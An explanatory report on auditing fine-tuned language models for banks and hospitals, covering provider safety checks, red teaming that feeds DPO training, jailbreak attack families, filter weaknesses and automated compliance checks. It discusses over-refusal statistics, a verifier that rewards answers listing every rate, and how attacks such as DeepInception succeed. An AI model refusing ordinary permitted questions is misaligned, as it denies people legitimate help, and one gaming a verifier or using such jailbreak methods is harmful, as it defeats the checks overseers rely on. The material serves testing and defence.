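Microsoft saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three available for deployment. If a bank trains for six passes and the best version came after the second, it may have to run the job again. Microsoft describes loss and token accuracy as metrics for SFT jobs. For DPO, a bank also needs the separate probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

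Amazon's training sessions let customers write their own training loop while Amazon runs the processors, so the customer's code can log whatever it computes. According to AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*, these sessions are available in two US Regions and Mumbai, which may rule them out for a European bank.

### The provider's safety checks

After each job, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and illicit acts. OpenAI blocks deployment if the model misses the pass threshold for any category, and the customer can see which categories the model failed. These tests are a useful independent check on preference training, which can accidentally weaken refusals.

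OpenAI's evaluation doesn't test the bank's own rules. One category covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, but a model could pass all 13 categories and still promise a customer a mortgage. An assistant trained for legitimate work, such as explaining card fraud to bank staff, might also fail the category for illicit acts, and the bank cannot adjust the pass mark. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

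Microsoft also runs safety evaluations on tuned models. When a customer pauses a job, for instance, the saved version becomes available only after those evaluations finish. Amazon provides tools for testing accuracy, bias and safety, and lets the customer set the standard a model must meet. This gives a bank's compliance department more control, but the bank has to stop a bad release itself.

### What a regulated customer can obtain

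| Item | OpenAI | Microsoft, GPT models | Amazon, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model version | Dated name | Dated name | Model ID, and public weights that the customer can hash |
| Training log | Job settings and events | Job settings and metrics | Metrics, plus links between data, job and model |
| Weights | No | No; copies stay within Microsoft's cloud | Yes |
| Data location | A matter for the contract | Fixed region in the Standard tier only | Customer's own storage, in a Region it chooses |
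| Retention | Customer should export its records | Last three checkpoints; customer can delete uploaded files | Customer decides |
| Safety results | Results by category | Provider's evaluation; customer should request the results | Results of the customer's own tests |
| Notice of retirement | Usually at least six months | At least 60 days | Saved weights have no retirement date |

Providers' guarantees about data location may not cover every pricing tier or feature. Microsoft's cheaper Global tier copies the data and weights to whichever region does the training. Microsoft's sample code for DPO selects that tier, so a bank that used the code unchanged would lose the regional guarantee. At Amazon, training data stay in the customer's storage, but AWS's *Serverless model customization* warns that some evaluation features may send data to other Regions in the same geography.

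Amazon's records are the most useful to an auditor. The service automatically links each model to its training data, job, evaluations and deployments. It also logs failed jobs, so a reviewer can see how many attempts preceded the model the bank released.

The last column doesn't apply to Nova. Amazon keeps tuned Nova models in its own storage, according to AWS, and customers run them through Bedrock, its hosted-model service. So a bank that chooses Nova is in much the same position as an OpenAI customer.

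### Reproducing last year's model

Suppose the bank tuned GPT-4.1 nano at OpenAI in December 2025 and used it to answer customers' questions until the shutdown in October. A customer complains that in March the assistant promised her a mortgage. An auditor now asks the bank to reproduce the model.

| Evidence | Holder | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs and the record of who judged them | Bank | Available, if the bank kept its own copy |
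| Base-model name, seed and settings | Bank and OpenAI | Available, but only OpenAI may know the β behind "auto" |
| Safety-check results | OpenAI, and the bank if it saved them | Depends on how long OpenAI keeps job records |
| Red-team prompts and answers | Bank | Available, if saved |
| Tests stored on OpenAI's Evals platform | OpenAI | Due to close on 30 November |
| System prompt stored as a reusable prompt at OpenAI | OpenAI | Due to close on 30 November |
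| Tuned model and its base model | OpenAI, if it kept them | Closed to customers since 23 October |

The system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before each conversation. It is easy to forget, but a tuned model may behave differently without the one it was trained with.

With good records, the bank can show which model it released, what it trained the model on and how the model answered the test prompts. It can also produce the March conversation if that was logged. But it can't ask the model new questions. If the auditor suspects that the assistant was more encouraging to customers with permanent jobs than to the self-employed, and nobody tested for that before October, the saved answers may not settle the matter.

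OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but the bank would have had to arrange this. Its other option is to retrain the model. OpenAI no longer offers the base model, but Microsoft still fine-tunes the same dated version of GPT-4.1 nano, though only for existing customers. If the bank qualifies, it can upload the same preference pairs there and compare the new model's behaviour with the old test report.

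In the original red-team test, 12 of 400 attacks produced a promise of credit. If 15 succeed against the retrained model, chance can easily explain the difference. If 30 succeed, chance almost certainly can't explain it, and the two models probably behave differently. A close match supports the original report but doesn't prove what the first model would have told the self-employed, because the platforms may train differently and the bank may not know the original β.

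If the bank had used Microsoft from the start, it could still run the tuned model. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the model, so the bank could redeploy it, pay by the hour and let the auditor submit any prompt until October 2027. If the bank had tuned Llama 3.1 8B at Amazon and saved the merged weights, it could load the file, confirm the hash and run the tests in any year. The file takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

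A bank with a hosted model should therefore start a final test when it receives a retirement notice. While the model still runs, the bank can let an independent reviewer choose new prompts, save every answer and export the job records. Microsoft gives 60 days' notice, which leaves little time for this, although it publishes a retirement date for most models at launch. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to withdraw a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

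The bank should also save a dated copy of the retirement schedule, because the dates can change. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for fine-tuned GPT-4o models. By June, Microsoft had extended that to 1 October. This change helped customers, but the lifecycle policy does not entitle them to an extension.

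The same problem affects any hosted model the bank uses as an LLM judge. Microsoft automatically upgrades many standard deployments when a model retires, and the new judge may score the same answers differently. Customers can turn the upgrade off, but the deployment then stops working when the model retires. For an audit, an outage is better than an automatic upgrade because somebody will notice it.

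### Hosting or holding the weights

Hosting has advantages for a bank with a small technical team. The provider supplies the processors, repairs faults and controls access, and OpenAI also blocks models that fail its safety checks. AWS points out that customers keep their accounts' existing regional data storage, access controls, audit trails and eligibility under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A hospital that bought its own servers would have to build and document much of this itself. These protections cover the infrastructure, but the customer is still responsible for what the model tells people.

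A bank that holds the weights can keep one version for as long as it likes and give an outside tester a complete copy. This is especially valuable for a credit assistant because the EU AI Act requires documentation to be kept for 10 years. Microsoft will support tuned GPT-4.1 models for about two and a half years from the base model's release. With a working model, an auditor can test an explanation instead of only reading it.

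A bank that holds the weights also has to protect the file from theft, keep compatible software and decide when the model is too old to use. It has to replace OpenAI's safety gate with its own. A bank that cannot do these things reliably may be safer with a hosted model and good exports.

With Amazon's service, a company can rent the training and still keep the weights, which removes the strongest objection to hosting. For a credit assistant, that is the better choice if an open-weight model performs well enough. A closed model is easier to justify for an assistant that only explains card fees, because a forced change of model mostly just costs money there. Such changes are frequent. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 retirements in eight weeks, and Microsoft's schedule listed no replacement for 20 of those models.

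## Red teaming that feeds training: Aloe in medicine and Vanguard in finance

General safety checks like OpenAI's don't test a company's own rules. To test them, the company has to run its own attacks on the model, and it will naturally want to train on the results. A research centre in Barcelona did this for a family of medical models called Aloe, and the investment company Vanguard did it for a rule against giving financial advice. Training on attacks usually makes a model harder to misuse. But the company can no longer use those attacks to prove that the model is safe, and badly chosen preference pairs can make the model refuse too much or too little.

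### What a general list of harms leaves out

Red teaming starts with a list of failures to look for. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one drawn up at the financial data company Bloomberg for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some of the list's 14 categories, such as offensive language, would suit any business, but others exist only because of financial rules. "Financial services impartiality" covers telling users what to buy or sell, predicting prices and suggesting a broker. "Financial services misconduct" covers passing on inside information, telling one trader what another is asking about, and suggesting trades that would manipulate a price. An answer to "Should I sell this bond before Friday?" can fall into these categories even if it contains no violent, hateful or rude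 language.

General lists that do mention financial advice may set the wrong rule for it. The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, allows specialised advice with a disclaimer, and Gehrmann and colleagues warn that this may not match the rules for financial firms. Their own list leaves out consumer lending, so the bank would have to add failures such as promising credit or inventing a reason for a rejection.

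They also tested whether existing filters could find the failures. At four red-team events, participants collected 7,340 answers from financial question-answering systems, and reviewers marked 772 as unsafe. Llama Guard 3, the best of four open-source filters in their standard settings, caught 12% of the unsafe answers. Adding the financial categories to its instructions raised this to 13%. The same change raised another filter, ShieldGemma, from 2% to 25%, but also increased the share of 649 ordinary business questions it flagged from none to 33%. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect the filters are too closely fitted to the categories their developers trained them on.

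This is a problem for red teaming because testers often use such a filter to decide which attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate may only mean that the filter missed successful attacks.

### Vanguard's automated search for financial advice

The University of Toronto's *Automating Financial AI Safety* describes how Luc Baier-Reinio, a master's student interning at Vanguard, built a tool that generates attacks automatically. People supply starting questions, the risk categories to probe and a set of persuasion strategies. The tool then runs a search that produces new questions over many rounds, and it reports the attack success rate.

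Baier-Reinio ran the tool on three small open-weight models with three objectives: toxic content, financial crime and financial advice. The published definition of the financial crime objective is ambiguous because it covers helping users detect fraud and money laundering, which a compliance officer would want the model to do. The intended failure is probably helping users avoid detection, but an auditor couldn't tell from the definition which answers counted as failures.

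To build the training data, Baier-Reinio ran the tool 16 times on the financial advice objective and collected 6,360 questions. He used two methods to produce safe answers. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written rules before it answers, and the rules here were Vanguard's conversation guidelines. In constitutional AI, a model revises an answer to fit stated principles, and here it removed anything that could still pass for financial advice. Baier-Reinio then fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, one of the three models, on the questions and safe answers.

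The university reports that the attack success rate fell, but it publishes no rate from before or after the training. The rate could have fallen from 60% to 50%, or from 60% to 5%. The university also does not say where the test questions came from. If they came from the same tool and objective, some improvement was likely even if the model had learned only to recognise the tool's style.

The training data contain one good answer per question instead of a pair, so the method is closer to SFT than to DPO. A company that wanted preference pairs could keep the forbidden answer that each attack produced, which the tool already generates, and mark it as rejected. An auditor would then have evidence of the original failure. One dataset can take tens or hundreds of thousands of calls to language models, and Vanguard expects to have to repeat the process for every new base model, new use or change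 in its guidelines.

### Aloe's two stages of DPO

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, give far more detail. Their team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built four medical models on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. (A later release, *Aloe-Vision*, also handles images.) The team began with SFT on about 2 million examples. It then merged each result with the version that the base model's own developer had tuned to follow instructions, and finished with two stages of DPO:

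| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical preferences, ranked by GPT-4 | 103,886 pairs | None |
| General preferences | 141,311 pairs | None |
| Safety preferences | 6,759 pairs | None |
| Red-team data | None | 24,143 pairs |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000002 | 0.0000001 |
| Passes through the data | One, in five equal chunks | One |
| GPU-hours for the 70B model | 1,276 | 98 |

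The Aloe team trained on the red-team data last because it considered that data the most critical. *ALIA 40b instruct 2606*, a 2026 general-purpose model from the same centre, went through a single DPO stage with 73,000 mixed preference pairs, about 59% of them for general helpfulness. The two models differ in too many other ways to show whether training on red-team data last works better than using a single mixed stage.

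An auditor would ask why Aloe's team mentions about 16,800 safety examples when its dataset list has only 6,759 in the first stage. The rest may have gone into the red-team set. The auditor would also ask which model served as the reference for each of the five chunks, since the published settings leave this out. If each chunk's result became the reference for the next, the changes could add up, as they could in the quarterly updates to the X-ray software.

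The team did not publish scores from before and after each stage. It compared only the finished models with the instruction-tuned versions from Meta and Alibaba. In this table, the medical score is the average accuracy on multiple-choice exams, and the attack success rate is the average over ten styles of attack:

| Base model | Medical score: developer's version | Medical score: Aloe | Attack success: developer's version | Attack success: Aloe |
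|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 67.9 | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0 | 70.4 | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 80.9 | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.3 | 82.5 | 14% | 8% |

The two large models became about half as easy to misuse and lost no medical accuracy. The 8B model became easier to misuse, with one attack style's success rate rising from 38% to 63%. Perhaps SFT weakened Meta's built-in protection and DPO restored only part of it, but nobody outside the team can check this without scores from between the stages.

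The averages also don't show that the large models' highest remaining rates, 16% and 18%, are for "inappropriate suggestions", the category that includes healthcare prompts and would matter most to a hospital. In a separate test, 49 medical experts compared answers to health questions from Reddit and showed no significant preference between Aloe and the developers' versions.

An experiment from the same centre isolates the effect of red-team pairs much better. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built Egida, one of the sources of Aloe's red-team data, by combining 2,949 dangerous requests with about 20 styles of attack. They gave the training prompts to each of four models. Each unsafe answer became the rejected answer in a preference pair, and one of two unrelated models supplied a safe answer as the chosen one. DPO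 on 2,153 to 6,410 such pairs reduced attack success rates by 10% to 30%. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, and the estimated cost was $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

Other researchers have since reused these pairs, and their provenance has already become confused. *DOG-DPO* (2026) attributes one set to strong teacher models such as Qwen2.5-7B, but in Egida that model wrote the rejected, unsafe answers.

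### Dividing attacks by family

Suppose an attack gets the bank's assistant to promise credit. The bank turns the attack into a preference pair, trains the model on it and tries the attack again, and it fails. The bank now knows that the repair worked, but it has learned little about attacks that were not in the training data, because the model may have learned only to refuse prompts that resemble this one.

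A tester can combine one style of attack with hundreds of questions, so splitting the prompts at random would put near-copies in both training and testing. In one set of adversarial prompts in the Aloe paper, every version of a question stays on the same side of the split. This keeps the test questions out of training, but the model can still train on the attack styles used in the test.

Egida separates its training and test data by both topic and attack style. The models trained on six topics, such as cybercrime and hate, and were tested on three others, including health, with mostly harder attack styles. The separation is still incomplete, because variants of one attack family, ReNeLLM, appear in both sets.

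Aloe's safety test came from an outside benchmark, but that doesn't guarantee that the attacks were new to the model either. One of the benchmark's ten attack styles, abbreviated DI, is apparently DeepInception, which is also a training style in Egida. Attacks in that style succeeded 9% of the time against the 7B Aloe model and 25% of the time against Alibaba's version. Aloe did worse on two other styles, at 36% versus 20% and 41% versus 26%. It also did better on some other styles, so the DI result doesn't prove that the model learned particular styles. But a reader who saw only the overall average of 27% would have no reason to ask whether it did.

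A bank with 12 families of attack could divide them like this:

| Set | Attack families | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Six | Source of preference pairs |
| Development | Two others | Choosing β, the number of pairs and when to stop |
| Release test | The remaining four | One test against a limit set beforehand |
| Reserve | New ones, written by outsiders after training | The next release test, if the bank trains on failures from this one |

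A family should include every variant of an attack method, such as paraphrases and translations. If the bank trains on a failure from the release test, that family belongs in the training set from then on. The bank should still rerun the old attacks to check that old faults haven't returned, but report those results separately. It also helps if the test attacks are written by different people, or a different generating model, than the training attacks, because any one author tends to repeat the same ideas.

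### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the release test consists of 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true attack success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The test therefore can't rule out a true rate of just under 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Under the EU AI Act, the bank chooses the limit, so it should also state the confidence level.

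The 1% limit applies to the whole mixture of attacks. If the 300 attempts include 30 from each of ten families, the limit for any single family is 9.5%. Attempts within a family are also unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, where all 30 succeed or fail together, the bank has only ten observations, and the overall limit rises to 26%.

The assumption of independence fails when attackers read each reply and adjust their next attempt. Their hundredth attempt builds on the first 99, so there is no fixed success rate to estimate. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt, with a constant 1% chance of success per attempt, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

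For adaptive attacks, the bank can count sessions instead of attempts. It might give 60 testers an hour each and record only whether each one succeeds. If none does, the upper limit on the success rate is about 5% of sessions. That limit applies to testers with similar skill and time, whereas a determined fraudster may have weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every success. If it detects a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes roughly $0.01/s$. Llama Guard 3 detected 12% of the unsafe answers in Bloomberg's test. With a judge that weak, 300 unflagged answers would be compatible with a true success rate of about 8%.

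Both the Aloe and Egida studies used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, which is better suited to the general harms they tested than to finance-specific violations. In a check on 1,000 answers, it agreed with human reviewers 78% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 75% of the time. A bank that used it to detect promises of credit would have no such evidence of agreement with human reviewers, so its compliance staff should read a sample of the answers that the judge passed.

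### How DPO can weaken refusals

Training on refusals can also make a model refuse less. As in the bank's mortgage pair, the DPO loss can improve while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

As a simplified example, suppose the bank's model initially gives the careful mortgage answer 30% of the time, the reassuring one 20% of the time, and other answers the remaining 50%. Training then produces log-ratios of −1 and −4:

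$$0.30 \times e^{-1} = 0.110 \qquad 0.20 \times e^{-4} = 0.004$$

The careful answer has fallen from 30% to 11%. This drop is harmless if the other 89% consists of different ways of declining to predict the result, but the training has made the assistant worse if it includes new ways of promising a mortgage.

Razin and colleagues first showed the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

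They then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal always beat an answer that complied. For over 70% of the requests, however, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test requests.

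When both answers are refusals, training that makes one less likely tends to drag the other down with it. Razin and colleagues measure the danger with a score called centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Suppose $H_w = (3, 1)$, so its squared length is 10. A rejected answer with $H_l = (3, 2)$ gives a score of $11 - 10 = 1$, and one with $H_l = (-1, 3)$ gives $0 - 10 = -10$. The pair with the higher score is more likely to cause displacement.

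To fix this, they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusal rates then rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

A bank that had paid experts to judge the pairs would lose most of that work if it threw away 85% of them. It makes more sense to avoid the problem when building the data, by pairing a refusal with an answer that breaks the rule. Egida's pairs are built this way, which may be one reason they made models safer.

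This advice doesn't necessarily rule out small edits, which keep a model from learning style instead of substance. In these experiments, similarity inside the model predicted displacement, but the number of differing words did not. A pair that differs by one decisive word may therefore be safer than a pair of differently worded refusals. Reviewers can't judge this similarity by reading the pairs, so the bank would have to compute the scores.

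Later systems have addressed the problem in different ways. Thomson Reuters added an SFT term for some of its data, and Apertus 1.0 used QRPO, which gives every answer its own target. *DOG-DPO* also selects its data, training on a subset of 30,000 safety pairs. With any of these methods, finding out which outputs gained the lost probability requires testing the finished model.

### When a refusal breaks the rules

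An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless and, in regulated work, would often break its own rules. If a parent asks a medical assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some tablets, refusing because the question is about poisoning delays urgent help. A bank assistant that refuses to discuss debt would break the rule about mentioning the hardship team.

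Red-team data encourage this kind of over-refusal because so many of the chosen answers are refusals. In the Egida study, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured it with questions that sound harmful but are safe. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that resisted attacks best, rose to over 20% with nearly 4,000 pairs. With 50,000 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the full set of safe questions and 70% of the hardest ones. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed, even with 100,000 examples. A safe number of pairs for one base model may therefore be far too many for another.

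Aloe's red-team stage used about six times as many pairs as it took to make Llama 3.1 70B over-refuse, and one of the Aloe models is built on Llama 3.1 70B. Aloe's learning rate was ten times lower, which may have prevented the same problem. The published evaluation of Aloe does not test for over-refusal, so a hospital would need to run its own test before relying on the model.

In finance, the rarer real attacks are, the more legitimate questions a filter blocks for each attack it stops. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example in which one question in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every attack, the filter blocks about 100 legitimate questions for each one. Some of the blocked questions will come from the bank's own fraud investigators, who have to ask about crime.

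The bank can measure over-refusal with a few hundred ordinary questions on the same subjects as its attacks, written by the people who handle such questions every day. It shouldn't count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", as the Egida study did, because that would count the careful mortgage answer as a refusal even though the policy requires that answer.

If the assistant refuses too much, the bank can add pairs in which the helpful answer is chosen and a needless refusal is rejected. These pairs could make the assistant more vulnerable to attacks, so the bank should rerun the attacks from its development set after adding them. Thomson's adversarial score fell sharply after a stage in which no synthetic pair had a refusal as its chosen answer, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests with unsafe ones in safety training.

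Before the release test, the committee should set limits on both successful attacks and refusals of harmless questions. If it limited only successful attacks, the tuning team could pass the test by making the assistant refuse more.

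## Generating audit records from the pipeline: Governance-as-Code and bills of materials

Limits on attacks and refusals help little if somebody can release a new version without running the tests. Most software teams already have an automated release pipeline that tests every new version and blocks it if a test fails. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) propose adding legal checks to that pipeline. They turn Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 43 criteria that a program can mark as passed or failed, and every result becomes an audit record. They designed this for the Act's old start date of 2 August 2026, but the delay to December 2027 changed little in those articles.

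### Checks before, at and after release

The criteria belong to six modules:

| When it runs | Module | Criteria | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Where the data came from |
| Before deployment | Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Whether a change calls for a new risk assessment |
| At the release gate | Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | Resistance to attacks, against a declared pass mark |
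| At the release gate | Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Whether answers vary with the user's age, income or origin |
| In use | Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Which actions a person must approve or review |
| In use | Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Whether logs are complete, protected and easy to export |

The criteria are short rules that Open Policy Agent, a free program, evaluates automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes other systems that use Open Policy Agent for similar checks. The outcome of each check is stored with its criterion and article number. An official who asks about Article 10 can call up every related result without reading training logs.

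The risk registry covers changes that the Act's trigger can miss. Suppose the bank's assistant looks up its answers in an index of policy documents. Rebuilding the index can change the answers but not the model's parameters, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. The registry compares the index's hash with the one from the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. It also reacts to new prompts, new adapters and shifts in the model's outputs. Minor signals lead to automatic attack tests within four hours, more serious ones to a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered capability to a full reassessment.

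The oversight module holds irreversible actions for approval. It lets reversible actions proceed but queues them for review. Staff check only a sample of routine answers.

### One dataset through the data-lineage module

The data-lineage module has three tiers of provenance, based on who controls the data. For the base model, it checks that the developer has published the training summary required by Article 53 in a machine-readable form. For fine-tuning and alignment data, it requires a source for every example, a record of the annotators, and the quality filters applied. For documents retrieved in use, it requires the exact version of the index and a log of what the system retrieved for each request. This division is sensible because it makes the bank fully document the preference pairs it paid for without making it document the 15 trillion training tokens it never had.

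Paul and Nandy tried the module on a high-risk advisory chatbot, built on an 8-billion-parameter model and 42,000 "expert pairs". These may have been questions with answers rather than preference pairs, but the second tier treats both alike. Two of the results looked like this in simplified form:

| Field | Passing record | Failing record |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Base model | Fine-tuning and alignment data |
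| Articles | 53, with 25 | 11 and 53 |
| Evidence found | The developer's training summary | 42,000 pairs, with a source for 67% |
| Evidence missing | None | Annotator records for the dataset; sources and a quality process for the 33% from a contractor |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Deleting the contractor's pairs would leave about 28,000 with a known source, but the annotator records would still be missing. The company would have to reconstruct them or have experts judge the pairs again. Typing "contractor" into every empty field would be much quicker and would pass a check that only looks for filled fields. Someone should therefore trace a random sample of pairs, perhaps 50, back to the people who judged them.

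The passing record is also limited evidence, because it shows that a summary exists but not that the summary is accurate or that the model is suitable for lending.

A company that uses DPO should add its own criterion, which compares each model's share of the chosen answers with its share of the rejected ones. A dataset could pass the second tier with complete provenance and still have the lopsided mix of models that caused sycophancy in the study by Blank and colleagues. A program could easily run this check and fail the dataset if the two shares differ too much.

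### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but a program needs a pass mark. Paul and Nandy calculate it as

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\mathrm{floor}},\; \tau_{\mathrm{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\mathrm{baseline}}$ is the level claimed in the provider's technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and $\tau_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. If the bank claims that its assistant withstands 97% of attacks, tolerates a drop of two points and uses a floor of 90%, the pass mark is 95%. The store keeps all three numbers and their sources, so an auditor can dispute any of them.

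The formula gives a bank a lower pass mark if it claims less. A bank that claims only 91%, for example, gets a pass mark of 90%. The floor is meant to prevent abuse of this, but there is no obvious published benchmark for promises of credit, so the bank would have to set its own floor.

The bias test has a similar weakness. The program sends the same request many times, varying only details such as the customer's age or income. It then measures eight features of the answers, including tone, caution and the number of disclaimers. The model passes if none of the features differs significantly between groups, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. Suppose the assistant adds a disclaimer to 20% of answers for one group and 30% for another. Chance could easily explain that difference with 50 answers per group, but not with 1,000. The bank should set the number of answers before the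 test and include it in the record.

The record needs the formula behind a sample-size check as well as the result, because even a declared confidence level can be ambiguous. The chatbot's team had reviewed 50 of 12,000 daily answers, and the system flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough, and the team was only nine short. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the team needed about 385.

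### Twelve findings in two systems

Paul and Nandy compared their system with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The automated checks found all 12 problems that the audit had confirmed, eight in the chatbot and four in a marketing text generator. The problems included a rise in the chatbot's rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, caused by three rebuilds of its index in six weeks, and prohibited advice produced by 8% of 200 attacks.

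The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work. The automated audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the program flagged. That leaves four hours for everything else, so the total presumably excludes writing the rules and choosing the thresholds. The checks before release added about 45 minutes to each new version.

Finding all 12 problems is a good start, but even if they were a random sample, checks that miss up to 22% of problems could produce the same result. The choice of test systems limits the evidence more. Both had several serious faults, so the study shows that the checks can find known problems, but not how often a system that passes the checks still breaks the law. A bank needs to know that before it relies on a pass. Paul and Nandy also don't report how many of the flagged failures were false alarms.

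### A bill of materials for a tuned model

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured inventory of a model's data and components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors added AIBOMs to SPDX, an international standard for software inventories. They considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, such as a dataset's origin, a model's training settings and its known biases.

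To test the result against the EU AI Act, the group listed 14 pieces of information required by Articles 49 and 60, which cover registering high-risk systems and testing them in real-world conditions. The inventory could represent 13 of them, but not the parties involved in testing. A company can enter a firm's contact details but can't explicitly record that the firm took part in the tests. This matters to a bank that hires outside red teamers, because an auditor will want to know who attacked the model and whether they were independent.

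The result is limited because Articles 49 and 60 do not contain the Act's requirements for data governance or technical documentation. Fields can also be left empty, since only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. In a trial at a multinational software company, the inventory had a place for everything in the company's ethics and legal checklists, but automatic tools could fill only 40% of the fields for models from other developers. An engineer at a start-up told the researchers that "we usually deprioritize documentation" and said they then spend a lot of time explaining things anyway.

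For the credit assistant, the bank's inventory should include the base model, the adapter, the preference dataset and the document index. It should also include the reference model, the LLM judge and any reward model used to filter pairs, although none of these runs in the finished assistant. The inventory has a field for training settings such as β. Its dataset fields describe a collection as a whole, so the bank still needs its own record of who judged each pair.

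An inventory is most useful when a problem arises outside the bank. For example, if a developer announces that a judge model was faulty, the bank can quickly list every assistant trained on pairs selected by that model.

### What each training method adds to the file

The records a company needs also depend on how it trained the model. The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues separates training methods by the data they use, which helps identify what a reviewer should examine. The table follows its categories and adds the reference model:

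| Method | Training data | Separate artefact to keep | Main question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | None | What are the licences, and how much did models write? |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Reference model | Were the annotators biased, and did they agree? |
| RLHF | Preference pairs | Reward model | The same, and does the reward model score accurately? |
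| Constitution-based training | Data generated from written principles | The constitution | Are the principles sound, and which version applied? |
| Training on verifiable rewards | Tasks that a program can check | The verifier | Does the verifier accept only correct answers? |

In the taxonomy's six-part profiles, DPO and RLHF differ only in the reward model, which may need an assessment of its own. The profiles deliberately leave out the loss function. A bank could switch from standard to length-normalised DPO, or cut β from 0.1 to 0.01, without changing its model's profile. It therefore needs a full training log alongside the profile. RLHF also requires a log of the answers generated during training and their scores, because these shape the model along with the original preference pairs.

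The taxonomy assumes that humans judged the preference pairs, which isn't true of many current pipelines. Language models judged most of the pairs for Apertus 1.5 and Thomson. For such pairs, the bank needs the judge model's version, its instructions, and a measurement of how often it agrees with experts.

With verifiable rewards, the risk moves from the annotators to the verifier software. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer that contains the correct overdraft rate. An answer that lists every rate the bank has ever charged would earn full reward, and training could teach the model to write such lists. The bank should keep the verifier's code and test it on wrong answers designed to fool it, as well as on ordinary ones. The second provenance tier in Governance-as-Code covers only data, so a company that uses a verifier or a reward model would have to write extra criteria for it.

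### Passing every check and breaking the rule

The bank's customer assistant could pass all 43 criteria and still promise mortgages to customers, because the criteria come from the Act and the rule against predicting credit decisions comes from the bank. It could pass because, for example, every preference pair has a named reviewer and the assistant withstands 96% of attacks, above the required 95%. The bank could add a criterion that allows such promises in at most 0.1% of answers, but an assistant that gives 12,000 answers a day could then pass while making 12 forbidden promises daily.

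This objection is strongest against checks on records, because the pairs in the sycophancy study could have passed them. It is weaker against the criteria that test behaviour, since the automated attacks on the chatbot did expose prohibited advice. But those tests cover only the attacks and features that somebody thought to include. An assistant that invents reasons for rejecting applicants could pass the bias test if it did so equally for every group.

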